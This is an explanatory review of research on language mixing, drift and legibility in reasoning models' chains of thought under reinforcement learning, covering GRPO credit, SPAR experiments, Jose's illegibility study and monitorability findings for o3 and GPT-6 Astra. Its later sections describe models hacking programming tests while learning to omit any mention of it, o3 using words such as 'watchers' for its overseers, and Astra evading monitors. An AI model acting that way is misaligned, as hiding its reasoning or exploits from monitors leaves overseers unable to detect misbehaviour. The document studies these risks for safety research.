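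The loss also doesn't show that mixing is better than reasoning in a single language. Given the same problems in English, QwQ scored 92.6% and mixed languages in only 0.6% of its answers, so reasoning almost entirely in English worked at least as well as mixing. Chinese was probably its weaker language for this kind of mathematics. On AIME, QwQ solved 53.3% of the problems in English and 36.7% in Chinese, though the test is too small to measure the gap precisely. The 5.6-point loss may therefore come partly from having to use a weaker language.

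Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, gave the opposite result. QwQ did better on these problems in Chinese (87.7%) than in English (84.3%), and blocking English during its Chinese reasoning raised its accuracy further. The researchers think the model habitually switches to English, which usually helps but lowers accuracy on problems it handles best in Chinese. On both sets, the model did at least as well reasoning only in the language that suited the problems as it did mixing languages.

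#### Choosing when to switch

The researchers then asked whether better-timed switches could improve accuracy. They took points where the model had switched languages, or might have, and generated the rest of the answer with and without the switch. They called a switch beneficial if only the version with it reached the right answer, and harmful if only the version without it did. Of the 2,670 cases they labelled on Gaokao Cloze, 76% were neutral, 14% beneficial and 10% harmful. Changing any word can change the rest of a solution, so some of the beneficial and harmful cases may have nothing to do with language. Replacing words with synonyms in the same language would show how many.

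The researchers used these labels to train a probe, a small neural network that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a switch will help. The probe blocked or forced switches while QwQ was writing. This raised accuracy by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze, compared with letting the model switch freely. Across five random divisions of the problems, the standard deviations were 1.01 and 2.12 points.

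These gains are small, and so are the tests. Each Gaokao Cloze test set had about 24 problems, so 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per test. A probe trained on Gaokao Cloze raised accuracy on AIME by 3.33 points, which is one problem out of 30, and a probe trained on MATH-500 did not raise it. The gains on the two main sets suggest that a few well-placed switches help a little. But even if all of the MATH-500 gain applies to the Chinese problems, QwQ would reach only about 92.2% on them, roughly what it scored in English with almost no mixing.

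### Mixing and wrong answers

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Logic-RL* that mixing languages makes reasoning worse. They trained a 7B Qwen model by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, which raised its average accuracy from 19% to 89%. They then compared the rewards of responses with and without particular words. Responses containing words from another language generally scored lower, and they recommended a penalty for mixing. Wang and colleagues cite this result as evidence against the view that mixing helps.

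But Xie and colleagues did not add or remove any foreign words, so they could not tell whether the words caused the errors. Their other results show that this kind of comparison can mislead. Responses containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher than average, while those containing "reevaluate" scored lower, though the hyphen is unlikely to have improved the reasoning. Responses containing "recheck" also scored poorly, which the researchers explained as a sign that the model was unsure of its answer. A Chinese word could also be a sign of uncertainty. QwQ sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

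Difficulty alone can produce this correlation. Wang and colleagues found that models generally mixed languages more as the puzzles gained characters, while accuracy fell, and more in college mathematics than in elementary mathematics. Suppose a model answers 100 easy puzzles, getting 90% right and mixing languages in 10, and 100 hard ones, getting 40% right and mixing languages in 50. Even if mixing has no effect on whether an answer is right, only 48% of the mixed responses will be right, compared with 72% of the rest, because most of the mixed responses come from hard puzzles.

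Comparing responses to the same question in the Tina-Open-RS1 checkpoints avoids this problem. Mixed-language responses mostly scored higher, but at one of the five checkpoints that produced both kinds, single-language responses did better (0.61 against 0.56).

The training run in *Logic-RL* also makes it unlikely that mixing Chinese into English responses seriously harmed accuracy. Chinese words gradually became more common in the responses while the model was being rewarded for correct answers and formatting. If those words had often caused mistakes, reinforcement learning should have made them rarer.

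## Experiments in which drift brings no gain in accuracy

A model's language can change during training without improving its answers. In the *Logic-RL* puzzles, Chinese words became more common without clear evidence that they helped. Other experiments have produced much stranger text, including strings of random tokens, while accuracy stayed level. These results help to explain how a language reward could remove a lot of odd text with almost no loss of accuracy.

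### Credit for tokens that did no work

GRPO gives equal credit to every token in a correct answer, so it also reinforces mistaken or irrelevant tokens. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this positive-credit contamination. In one of its examples, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answers a geometry problem written in English. The output opens with a pointless table, a broken formula, some Korean and the word "Daisy", then restates the problem and gives the correct answer. Its advantage was +2.65. With eight outputs per question and rewards of 0 or 1, a correct output gets this value only when the other seven are wrong. GRPO therefore reinforced the Korean in the model's one correct output as strongly as the mathematics.

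Unlikely tokens also get a larger update each time they appear. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the size of the update depends on $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token. This factor is 0.999 for a token with a probability of 0.001 and only 0.05 for one with a probability of 0.95. The $p(1-p)$ rule combines this factor with how often the token appears. Nonsense words rarely appear, but when one turns up in a correct answer, its update is about 20 times as large as those for the predictable words around it.

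Wrong answers push the other way. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, argue that tokens common to right and wrong answers receive opposite pushes that largely cancel. If $m_i$ is the number of times a token appears in output $i$, a simplified version of their formula gives the net push on it as

$$S = \sum_i A_i m_i = \sum_i A_i (m_i - \bar m)$$

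where $\bar m$ is the average count. The two forms are equal because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Take a group of 16 outputs with four correct, which have advantages of +1.73, and 12 wrong, which have −0.58. If all 16 contain ten copies of a useless token, the pushes cancel exactly. If one correct output contains all the copies there are, the net push is +17.3.

In real training runs, Cheng and colleagues found that nearly half the tokens became less likely when their output's advantage was positive, or more likely when it was negative. When they trained on correct outputs alone, this mostly stopped, and formatting and template tokens received the largest share of the reinforcement. Training on wrong answers therefore normally limits how much useless tokens are reinforced. This effect weakens when a batch contains very few right answers or very few wrong ones. It also weakens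 when the training software splits a batch at random, because a correct output and a wrong one that share a useless token may then fall into separate updates. Keeping each question's outputs together and balancing right and wrong answers raised the average accuracy of a 7B mathematics model from 37.8% to 45.0%, and improved two smaller models by 4.2 and 1.7 points.

The pushes on a token can cancel only if that token appears on both sides. A model choosing nonsense from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens may write a particular token in only one output, in which case its push isn't cancelled.

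Lou and colleagues tried giving such tokens less credit. Their method, TACO, flags tokens in correct answers that are far less likely than the model's usual choice at that point. When one word has nearly all the probability, TACO flags any token with a probability below 1%. When 50 words are about equally likely, the threshold drops to 0.02%. Flagged tokens lose up to 90% of their credit. Compared with ordinary GRPO, TACO raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points in the four models tested. Taking credit from randomly chosen tokens at the same rate lowered accuracy in the one model on which they tried it.

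Discouraging strange tokens raised accuracy in these runs. But TACO detects unlikely tokens, and many of those are readable. Some are also useful, since removing all their credit instead of most of it lowered average accuracy from 31.7% to 29.1%. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* likewise finds that low-probability tokens are essential to the gains from reinforcement learning. The higher accuracy in the TACO runs suggests that much of the oddity in correct answers is noise, but it doesn't show that all of it is.

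### Vestigial reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, argues that much of what a trained model writes is left over from training. Some of it never had a function, like 1a3orn's spandrels, and some was once useful but no longer is. Outcome-based reinforcement learning creates no particular pressure to remove either kind.

The post reports a test of this on a model from *Do models say what they learn?*, a study in which researchers trained a 7B chat model to judge loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving all Canadians. The model learned to follow such rules but rarely mentioned the deciding attribute in its reasoning. When Andy Arditi, one of the researchers, made the trained model give its recommendation without any reasoning, its agreement with the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for an analysis.

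The post concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But if the rule approved about half the applications, guessing would score 50%, so the model kept only 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing. The written reasoning may therefore have helped more than the post suggests, even though it didn't mention the rule.

The loan study's results on which attributes the model mentioned are better evidence that reward can change wording even when the new wording isn't useful. After training, the model tended to mention an attribute more if mentioning it had correlated with correct decisions before training, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones. One rule was to approve only applicants with a negative net income. The post suggests that an untrained model that discusses income will usually favour a high one and decide wrongly, so training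 favours answers that discuss something else, such as the applicant's degree, even though discussing the degree doesn't help the model decide.

All this text was ordinary English, so the loan model had not drifted in a way that affects readability. The result still bears on drift because a model can rewrite a passage it doesn't use, even as nonsense, without losing reward. How much of a chain of thought goes unused depends on the task. A loan decision needs no written working, whereas a competition problem needs a lot, and the post's author expects only part of the text on such problems to be vestigial. A commenter adds that a length penalty would probably remove most useless text. The author agrees, but warns that it would also reward a model for packing hidden reasoning into fewer tokens.

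### Nonsense tokens at high temperature

Julian H and colleagues in SPAR, an AI safety research programme, tried to make models drift. They published their results in January 2026 as *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*. They used GRPO to train the 1.5B and 7B models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, usually with 128 questions per step and five outputs per question. Most runs used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and some used Big-Math, a larger collection that includes harder problems.

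Raising the sampling temperature had the strongest effect. At a temperature of 1.5, a token that would normally be 10,000 times less likely than the most likely one is only about 460 times less likely, so the model samples unlikely tokens much more often. The researchers also added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for unpredictable text. In several runs with both, odd tokens became more common during training while accuracy on GSM8K held steady or rose.

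In one example, the 1.5B model works out how many weeks a girl must babysit to afford an $800 phone after a $240 trade-in. Its reasoning contains emoji, fragments of programming code and scraps of Arabic, Korean, Thai and Russian. Between these fragments, it subtracts 240 from 800, divides 560 by 80 and gets 7, in plain English. The researchers found the same pattern in nearly every transcript. The nonsense sometimes replaced a name or an opening phrase, but the steps needed for the answer remained readable.

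Some tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred across runs with different random seeds, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Something in the original model probably made these tokens easier to reinforce, perhaps an unusually high probability in many contexts.

These GSM8K runs are not quite neutral drift, because the entropy bonus rewarded the model for being unpredictable. When the researchers removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3, they saw little or no nonsense. A longer run on about 64,000 Big-Math problems, at a temperature of 1.5 with no bonus, comes closer to neutral drift. The model eventually wrote some nonsense even when tested at the ordinary temperature of 1, but it still answered correctly. The researchers don't know why the bonus was necessary to produce nonsense on GSM8K but not on Big-Math.

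Training at high temperature is also unrealistic, as they acknowledge, and it garbled the final answers along with the reasoning. The model had to learn to solve problems while random words kept appearing in its output. This is good evidence that even a 1.5B model can learn to ignore nonsense in its own reasoning, but weaker evidence that ordinary training will produce much nonsense.

The claim that the nonsense did not help the model reason rests on reading the transcripts. In a footnote, the researchers suggest a stronger test: fine-tune the base model separately on the original outputs and on the same outputs with the nonsense deleted, then compare the results. This would let the model adapt to the cleaned text, which deleting text from a finished chain of thought does not.

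### Rewards for divergence and for brevity

In some runs, the SPAR researchers reversed the sign of GRPO's Kullback–Leibler penalty, which rewarded the model for diverging from its reference model. The model frequently solved the problem in normal English, rather than inventing a new way to reason, and then filled hundreds of tokens with repeated punctuation or copies of the answer. This raised the divergence without risking the correct answer. When the researchers asked one model what its repeated text meant, it mostly went over the solution again. At a low temperature of 0.3, models trained with the reversed term often stayed fully readable, even after two passes through GSM8K.

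Pressure to be brief seemed more likely to produce a useful private language, since a model that could say more in fewer tokens would get a higher reward. The researchers gave the 7B model a token budget and usually subtracted 0.002 from the reward for every token above or below it. At that rate, missing the budget by 500 tokens lowered the reward as much as a wrong answer.

A mild version of this worked well. After 8,000 examples, the model used about 270 tokens when the budget was 10 and got 86.5% of those problems right, compared with 88.8% when the budget was 500. Under stronger pressure, in a run of about 30,000 examples with a fixed budget of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped doing useful reasoning and learned to hit the length exactly. In another run, the researchers gradually lowered the budget from 300–500 tokens to 0–200. The model ended at about 180 tokens, and its accuracy fell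 from a peak of 80% to 47%, though its reasoning was still generally legible, if not always coherent.

A denser language would have raised accuracy by up to 33 points in that last run, but the model didn't find one. This counts against the idea that efficient private languages are close to English and that models drift into them easily. It is weaker evidence on whether such a language exists, because small models trained in short runs may simply have failed to find it.

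A commenter on the post reported the opposite problem while training Qwen3-4B-Thinking to forecast events. The model's reasoning kept getting shorter because the task was too hard for it, so he penalised lengths outside a set window. A window of 600 ± 400 tokens produced normal text, 1,000 ± 200 produced strange text, and one around 1,600 produced complete gibberish. He had deleted the logs, so the only evidence is one transcript and his recollection. His explanation is still plausible. A model that must write more than it can use will fill the space with harmless text, which doesn't have to make sense.

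### Whether longer training would put the nonsense to use

Another commenter expects that models will eventually begin to use their gibberish, because it is already in their output and using it occasionally should earn at least as much reward as never using it. On this view, the SPAR runs show an early stage of the process. The commenter predicts a confusing series of results, with some models ignoring their gibberish, others using it when ordinary words would work equally well, and a few depending on it. The researchers also say that longer training might lead models to use the gibberish.

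The SPAR runs were too short to settle whether drift can improve accuracy. At the usual settings, training on 64,000 problems takes 500 steps and produces 320,000 outputs, about 6% of the number R1-Zero produced in training. Research on filler tokens shows that such a gain is possible in principle. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reviews experiments in which meaningless tokens, such as a pause token, improved reasoning by giving the model more steps of computation before it answered. But researchers designed those tokens and trained the models to use them.

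Lou and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They doubled the length of training for two models, to 600 and 500 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off and then fell under ordinary GRPO, but kept rising when unlikely tokens received less credit. If the models had been learning to exploit their odd tokens, giving those tokens full credit should have helped more as training went on. These runs were still much shorter than R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, so they don't rule out a later change.

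Only one of the commenter's three outcomes would increase the accuracy lost by making reasoning readable. A model that uses its gibberish but could reason as well in English would lose no accuracy once training had taught it to use English.

### Informativeness and accuracy during ordinary training

The SPAR researchers had to use unusual settings to get much nonsense. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied ordinary GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format only. They trained Qwen3-4B and the 1.5B model distilled from R1 for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these. They measured monitorability, which is how much an observer can learn from the chain of thought about what influenced the answer. In most tests they added a hint to the question and used another model as a monitor to look for the hint's influence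 in the reasoning. The score is the share of influenced answers the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears, so rates of 80% and 90% give 0.72.

Monitorability rose quickly at first, then stalled or fell. For models trained on mathematics, the score rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and fell by 0.04 over the next 500. With training on science, it rose by 0.06 and then stopped rising. With the most varied mixture, however, it rose by 0.15 and then by a further 0.09. Average performance kept improving in most runs. Its correlation with monitorability was weak, and the sign changed with the model and the subject.

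The late loss in mathematics is small, and measuring from a peak exaggerates it, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high. Monitorability also differs from legibility, since a fluent chain of thought can omit the hint entirely. The result is still relevant to drift because an unrewarded property of the reasoning rose and fell with no steady relation to accuracy. Xiong and colleagues link the early gains mainly to the model producing a narrower range of responses and paying more attention to the prompt, rather than to greater reliance on its written reasoning.

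### How strong a reward neutral drift requires

When drift brings no accuracy, a language reward has no competing gain to overcome, only noise. Suppose the reward adds a force of $-s\,p(1-p)$ to the equation for neutral drift, where $s$ is its strength and $B$ the batch size. An unreadable phrasing that starts with a share $p_0$ then takes over with probability

$$\frac{e^{2Bs p_0}-1}{e^{2Bs}-1}$$

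Without the reward, a phrasing that starts at 2% has a 2% chance of taking over, as before. With $B = 500$ and $s = 0.01$, the reward shrinks a rare phrasing by only about 1% per unit of time, yet the chance of it taking over falls to about 1 in 100,000. A real model is far more complicated than this equation, but the calculation shows how a weak reward can stop neutral drift almost completely.

The strength of the reward needed to keep a model in one language is therefore a clue to how much the model gains by switching. A bonus of 0.1 was enough for Mistral's model but not for the 1.5B model in *Think Natively*, which had much more to gain. DeepSeek's ablation looks more like Mistral's case. Consistency fell without the reward, which also fits this reading if training was reinforcing useless words along with good reasoning.

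A weak reward can only stop the drift it detects, and DeepSeek's word counter would have given "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" the full score. A language model judge would detect them, but the SPAR researchers cite an earlier experiment in which models easily learned to fool judges of legibility during reinforcement learning.

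## How readable the reasoning of released models is

A language-consistency reward gives the maximum score to any chain of thought written entirely in the right language, even if nobody can follow it. OpenAI and Apollo Research published examples in their joint research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers don't want. One example, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, reads: "But we may produce disclaim disclaim vantage. Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible." All 13 words are English, so the passage would score 1.0 under DeepSeek's formula. Replacing "produce" with its Chinese equivalent would lower the score to 0.92 but wouldn't make the passage harder to follow for someone who reads both languages.

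On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text.

Other words are harder to catch because they look normal. OpenAI compared checkpoints from o3's capability training and found that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and came to refer more often to whatever was overseeing or grading the model. The researchers found these terms only after a lot of manual reading. Someone who saw "the watchers" in a single transcript could easily think they understood it, and an automated judge could just as easily rate it as readable.

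Researchers also disagree about whether legibility means that a person can follow the text or that a weaker model can use or check it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used the second definition in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models, showed two small models progressively longer openings of each, and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness.

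The trend is weak. The accuracy and helpfulness ranks that Roytburg and colleagues list for the 12 models have a correlation of only about −0.17, and Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. A strong model may also leave out steps it doesn't need while writing in ordinary English, which a language reward would not prevent.

### Jose's study of 14 models

Arun Jose tried to measure how often reasoning becomes unreadable in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (October 2025). He gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, removing the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. He classed the other four as non-reasoning models: DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

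GPT-4o scored the chains of thought for illegibility, with higher scores for less legible text. In Jose's examples, text scored at 3 is condensed, and text scored above 5 is difficult to monitor. An R1 excerpt scored at 5 contains the phrase "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where the composer's name "Sibelius" replaces half the name of a molecule. Text scored at 7 or 8 contains a few relevant words among unrelated ones.

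Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning. R1-Zero's illegibility score averaged 4.59, R1's 4.30 and QwQ's 3.78, while the two distilled models averaged about 3.3. Reasoning usually became less legible as it went on, and it was less legible on harder questions even after Jose adjusted for length. But the models always returned to readable text for the final answer, so they had not lost the ability to write coherently after thousands of words. Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause, because DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text.

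He tested whether QwQ used its illegible text by cutting each chain of thought where the score first reached 6 and making the model answer from what came before. His summary of the study gives a 36% increase in incorrect answers, while the paper's abstract gives a 53% drop in accuracy. The two figures can describe the same result. If both are relative changes, accuracy fell from about 40% to 19%, and errors rose from about 60% to 81%. If the 36% is in percentage points, accuracy fell from about 68% to 32%. The first reading is more likely, since R1 got only about 37% of these questions fully right.

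The cut removed the gibberish along with any readable reasoning that came later, and it ended the work early. A model stopped halfway through a clear solution would lose accuracy too. Cutting readable chains of thought at similar points would show how much of the drop came from stopping early. Without that comparison, the result shows only that QwQ needed something after the cut, which may not have been the gibberish.

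Jose's other test is more relevant to drift pressure. He sampled 100 answers from QwQ to each question and checked whether the more legible ones were correct more often. They were on some questions but not others. The average correlation was 0.061, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. With 100 answers, the correlation for a single question has a standard error of about 0.1, so many of the differences between questions could be due to chance.

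If illegible reasoning were much better, the illegible attempts should have succeeded more often. Jose concluded that it probably wasn't much better, and that training a model to write legibly need not reduce its performance much. His preferred explanation was vestigial reasoning, in which training reinforces text that isn't part of the actual reasoning. The comparison can't rule out a benefit, though. If QwQ writes illegibly mainly when it is stuck, those attempts would tend to fail anyway, which could hide a real benefit from the illegible text.

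### Running R1 through another provider

Jose had accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models. The blogger nostalgebraist found the results surprising because R1's reasoning was normally clear in his experience. He knew that some hosts ran the model badly, which could make it write "token soup", his term for a jumble of words that looks almost random. A bad setup can garble the final response as well as the reasoning.

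In 2026, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code through Novita instead of Targon, the host Jose had used. Each run covered the first 100 questions, with three answers to each, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning as before.

| DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Chains of thought scoring 5 or more (%) | 34.9 | 0.5 |
| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more (%) | 20.3 | 0 |
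| Correct answers (%) | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Partially correct answers (%) | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| Incorrect answers (%) | 40.3 | 28.8 |

With about 300 answers from each host, chance could easily explain the 3.9-point difference in fully correct answers, but it is much less likely to explain the 11.5-point drop in incorrect ones, which is about three standard errors. The differences were largest on the questions where the Targon chains were least legible. When a question's three Targon chains averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of the Targon answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the Novita answers to the same questions.

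Much of R1's apparent illegibility therefore probably came from how Targon hosted the model, and the gibberish came with worse answers. Both hosts seem to have used the same reduced numerical precision, so precision alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its own service, so there was no official version to compare with. But R1 can reason legibly and do at least as well, so the garbled text did not make its reasoning more effective.

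Jose accepted the main criticism, agreeing that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have checked which hosts were running the models correctly. He had also heard that the judge scored some reasoning badly when it was readable but hard to follow. He thought a short blog post about a subset of the results would have been more appropriate.

He still defended the two QwQ experiments as interesting. He thought the results for Qwen models depended less on the host, though he wasn't confident of this. He also said that a model might use an illegible passage to reach an answer even if a readable one would have worked better, a possibility that comparing hosts can't confirm or rule out. That would still worry someone who relies on reading the reasoning. Nostalgebraist agreed, and explained that he had meant only that the gibberish didn't help compared with what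 R1 could do if it had to write legibly, which is the comparison that matters for the accuracy cost.

### Whether models drift by default

The same researchers have argued at length about whether outcome-based reinforcement learning normally makes reasoning hard to read. Much of the argument was in the comments on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post in which 1a3orn claims that most of the odd language in open models comes from human writing.

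1a3orn studied DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model that DeepSeek trained with both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. Given puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model began in fairly complete sentences and then became terser. It left out verbs and the spaces after commas, and occasionally used a Chinese word for something like "at least". It seems to have developed a compressed language to avoid the length penalty.

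But the abbreviations saved almost no tokens. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. Optimising for length should have produced shorter text. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the way people write quick notes.

The Chinese also contained mistakes that people make when typing. One transcript has 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". The last characters of the two phrases sound the same, so people who type Chinese phonetically often confuse them. A model doesn't type phonetically, so it probably learned the mistake from people's informal writing.

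1a3orn points out that DeepSeek's language reward could penalise a model for mixing languages even if it had copied a bilingual person's notes word for word. If training the model to stop mixing languages then lowered its accuracy, the loss would show that informal notes are a useful way to work, rather than that the model had been developing a private language.

#### The case that o3 is unusual

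Nostalgebraist argues that the reasoning of OpenAI's models, especially o3, is much stranger than that of other developers' models. He has read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families, and found all of it much closer to ordinary English. Some of those models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. On one chemistry question, R1 worked through whether a compound's name was consistent, while o3 wrote "But vantage illusions parted."

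If high performance required this kind of language, models from other companies should have developed it too. He suspects the outcome depends on details such as how the model wrote before reinforcement learning. A model that starts with clear reasoning may keep it, because nothing pushes it towards anything else.

Nostalgebraist also asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of words that it often writes. It tried ciphers, word lengths and synonyms, decided that the phrase might be nonsense, and then repeated the phrase 14 times. It never connected the words with its own habit of writing them. Nostalgebraist takes this as a hint that the words carry little meaning for the model. The test is indirect, since a model can use a word effectively without being able to explain it.

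1a3orn adds that the OpenAI examples shouldn't count as several independent cases. 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained later models partly on o3's reasoning. If so, those models would inherit o3's vocabulary even if their own reinforcement learning never encouraged it.

#### The case that legible models were made legible

Bronson Schoen, who worked on the research behind the published o3 excerpts, thinks drift happens unless developers prevent it. Schoen expects words to gradually take on new meanings, as "watchers" did, until people can no longer rely on the text to spot misbehaviour. Schoen does not claim that models invent whole languages.

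On this view, Claude's clear reasoning is poor evidence against drift because Anthropic trained for clarity, deliberately or not. Anthropic has said that it directly supervised chains of thought in reinforcement learning for models before Claude 4.5. Later models still learned from the earlier models' reasoning before their own reinforcement learning, and some of their chains of thought reached the graders by accident. Schoen also notes that Claude writes full sentences, although length penalties should produce clipped phrases such as "linter complaining".

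Schoen objects to attributing every odd model to a separate training mistake, because such explanations come only after the fact. GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, mixed far more text in non-Latin scripts into its reasoning than earlier OpenAI models did. Apollo found that these words often fit the meaning of the surrounding English and were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

1a3orn at first dismissed the strangest o3 excerpts as perhaps one in a thousand. After another participant pointed to the word frequencies, 1a3orn conceded that the odd words were very common.

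Nostalgebraist replied that Schoen's view seemed impossible to test, because Schoen counted unreadable reasoning as evidence of drift, while readable reasoning might have been trained in by the developer. Both criticisms are fair, since the companies disclose too little about their training to show which models' chains of thought were put under pressure.

R1's clear reasoning doesn't favor either side, because DeepSeek trained it with readable cold-start data and a language-consistency reward. R1-Zero used neither in training, and DeepSeek found its reasoning hard to read, which supports Schoen. But nostalgebraist remembers even R1-Zero's reasoning as much clearer than o3's.

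Jose's scores don't show whether DeepSeek's efforts made much difference. R1-Zero scored only 0.29 points higher than R1 using the Targon score for R1, but the gap would be 2.3 points using the Novita score. R1-Zero may also have had a bad host, and nostalgebraist did not run it again.

The two sides disagree mainly about how far models drift when nobody intervenes, and less about how much accuracy is lost by preventing drift. Schoen thinks companies could probably keep reasoning readable without losing much performance if they were disciplined about it. Nostalgebraist doubts that the need for capability strongly determines how legible current models are. 1a3orn expects better training to improve both performance and readability. Drift could be widespread and still add little accuracy, as neutral drift would.

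Schoen, however, cites earlier work on prover–verifier games, in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, as a sign that legibility reduces performance. That requirement is much stricter than staying in English, so we can infer little from DeepSeek's small loss about how much performance it would sacrifice.

### Safety training and o3's strangest text

The best-known o3 excerpts may not come from training for correct answers. Schoen and colleagues later obtained and released a few chains of thought from a version of o3 that had been through capability training but not safety training. Words such as "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common in them, but repetitions like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer than in the finished model.

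The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought, in which OpenAI trained o3 to imitate examples of reasoning about its safety rules. Schoen originally blamed capability training for the repetitions, but now attributes them almost entirely to this later stage. Both sides were surprised that a step OpenAI applied directly to the reasoning, for safety, seems to have made it less readable.

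If so, the reward for correct answers didn't produce most of the strangest passages, so they don't show what o3 gained by abandoning English. A model that repeats the same phrase 14 times is probably wasting tokens. Schoen agrees that the identical repetitions are almost certainly useless, but disagrees that every strange word is. A remark that "watchers" might check the answer can affect what the model does next, so deleting it could change the result.

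The early checkpoint still supports part of Schoen's case, because its vocabulary had shifted during capability training, before the later fine-tuning. Nostalgebraist agreed that the released examples lacked the endless loops, but still found them less legible than reasoning from any other company's model he had worked with. Only a few of these early transcripts are public, so it is hard to say how typical they are.

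The episode also shows that training on reasoning text doesn't reliably make it clearer. How a developer trains on the chain of thought probably matters more than whether it does. DeepSeek fine-tuned on examples it had chosen and rewritten for readability, whereas OpenAI's fine-tuning had a different purpose and apparently made an existing habit worse.

### When readable reasoning reveals less

Training a model to make its reasoning readable can lower its accuracy, and it may also teach the model to write text that looks good but leaves out what an overseer most needs to see. An accuracy score would not show this omission.

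Suppose a model learns to pass programming tests by exploiting a flaw in them. Four sampled outputs all use the exploit and earn the full reward for correctness. Two mention it in an awkward aside, so a readability judge scores them 0.9 and the other two 1.0. Because only the judge's scores differ, GRPO gives the two outputs that mention the exploit an advantage of −1 and the two that don't +1, as in the earlier all-correct group. Training makes the model less likely to mention the exploit but does nothing to discourage its use. Accuracy stays the same and measured readability improves.

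DeepSeek's word counter is less likely to cause this, because it ignores what the words mean and scores a confession in English as highly as a denial. For the same reason, it can't penalise private vocabulary made of English words, such as "disclaim disclaim vantage". A judge that scored meaning could penalise such vocabulary, but its other criteria would also shape the reasoning. DeepSeek took this kind of risk when it scored R1's chains of thought for harmlessness.

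OpenAI says it wants to keep chains of thought useful for monitoring for as long as possible, and describes grading them directly during reinforcement learning as one of the clearest risks. It worries that rewarding a model for well-behaved reasoning could teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. OpenAI nevertheless found that graders had accidentally seen chains of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models.

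The company investigated and presented evidence that accidentally grading the chain of thought during RL had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the company's analysis. Exposure to a grader therefore doesn't always do noticeable harm, perhaps because these graders weren't set up to reward any particular style of reasoning. Deliberately rewarding reasoning for looking safe would be a harsher test of monitorability.

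#### GPT-6 Astra

A model can also become harder to monitor without its wording becoming stranger. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model's chains of thought were harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

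The system card's definition, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, concerns how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves, not how easy the text is to read. Astra could write a clear paragraph that never mentions the misbehaviour and still score badly. In contrast, o3's reasoning about "watchers" is hard to read, but a monitor that recognised the word could use it as a warning sign.

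OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions and under conditions that encouraged it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the finding that Astra-class models could evade the company's monitors came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. It also reports that Astra broke safety and security rules less readily than GPT-5.6 Sol overall in its alignment tests. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research programme.

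None of this shows how much accuracy Astra would lose by writing more openly. Measuring that would require comparing a version of the model trained to include the relevant information with one that wasn't. Astra's architecture doesn't readily explain the omissions either. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the safety experts alarmed by the design worried mainly that other companies might take it further, not that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

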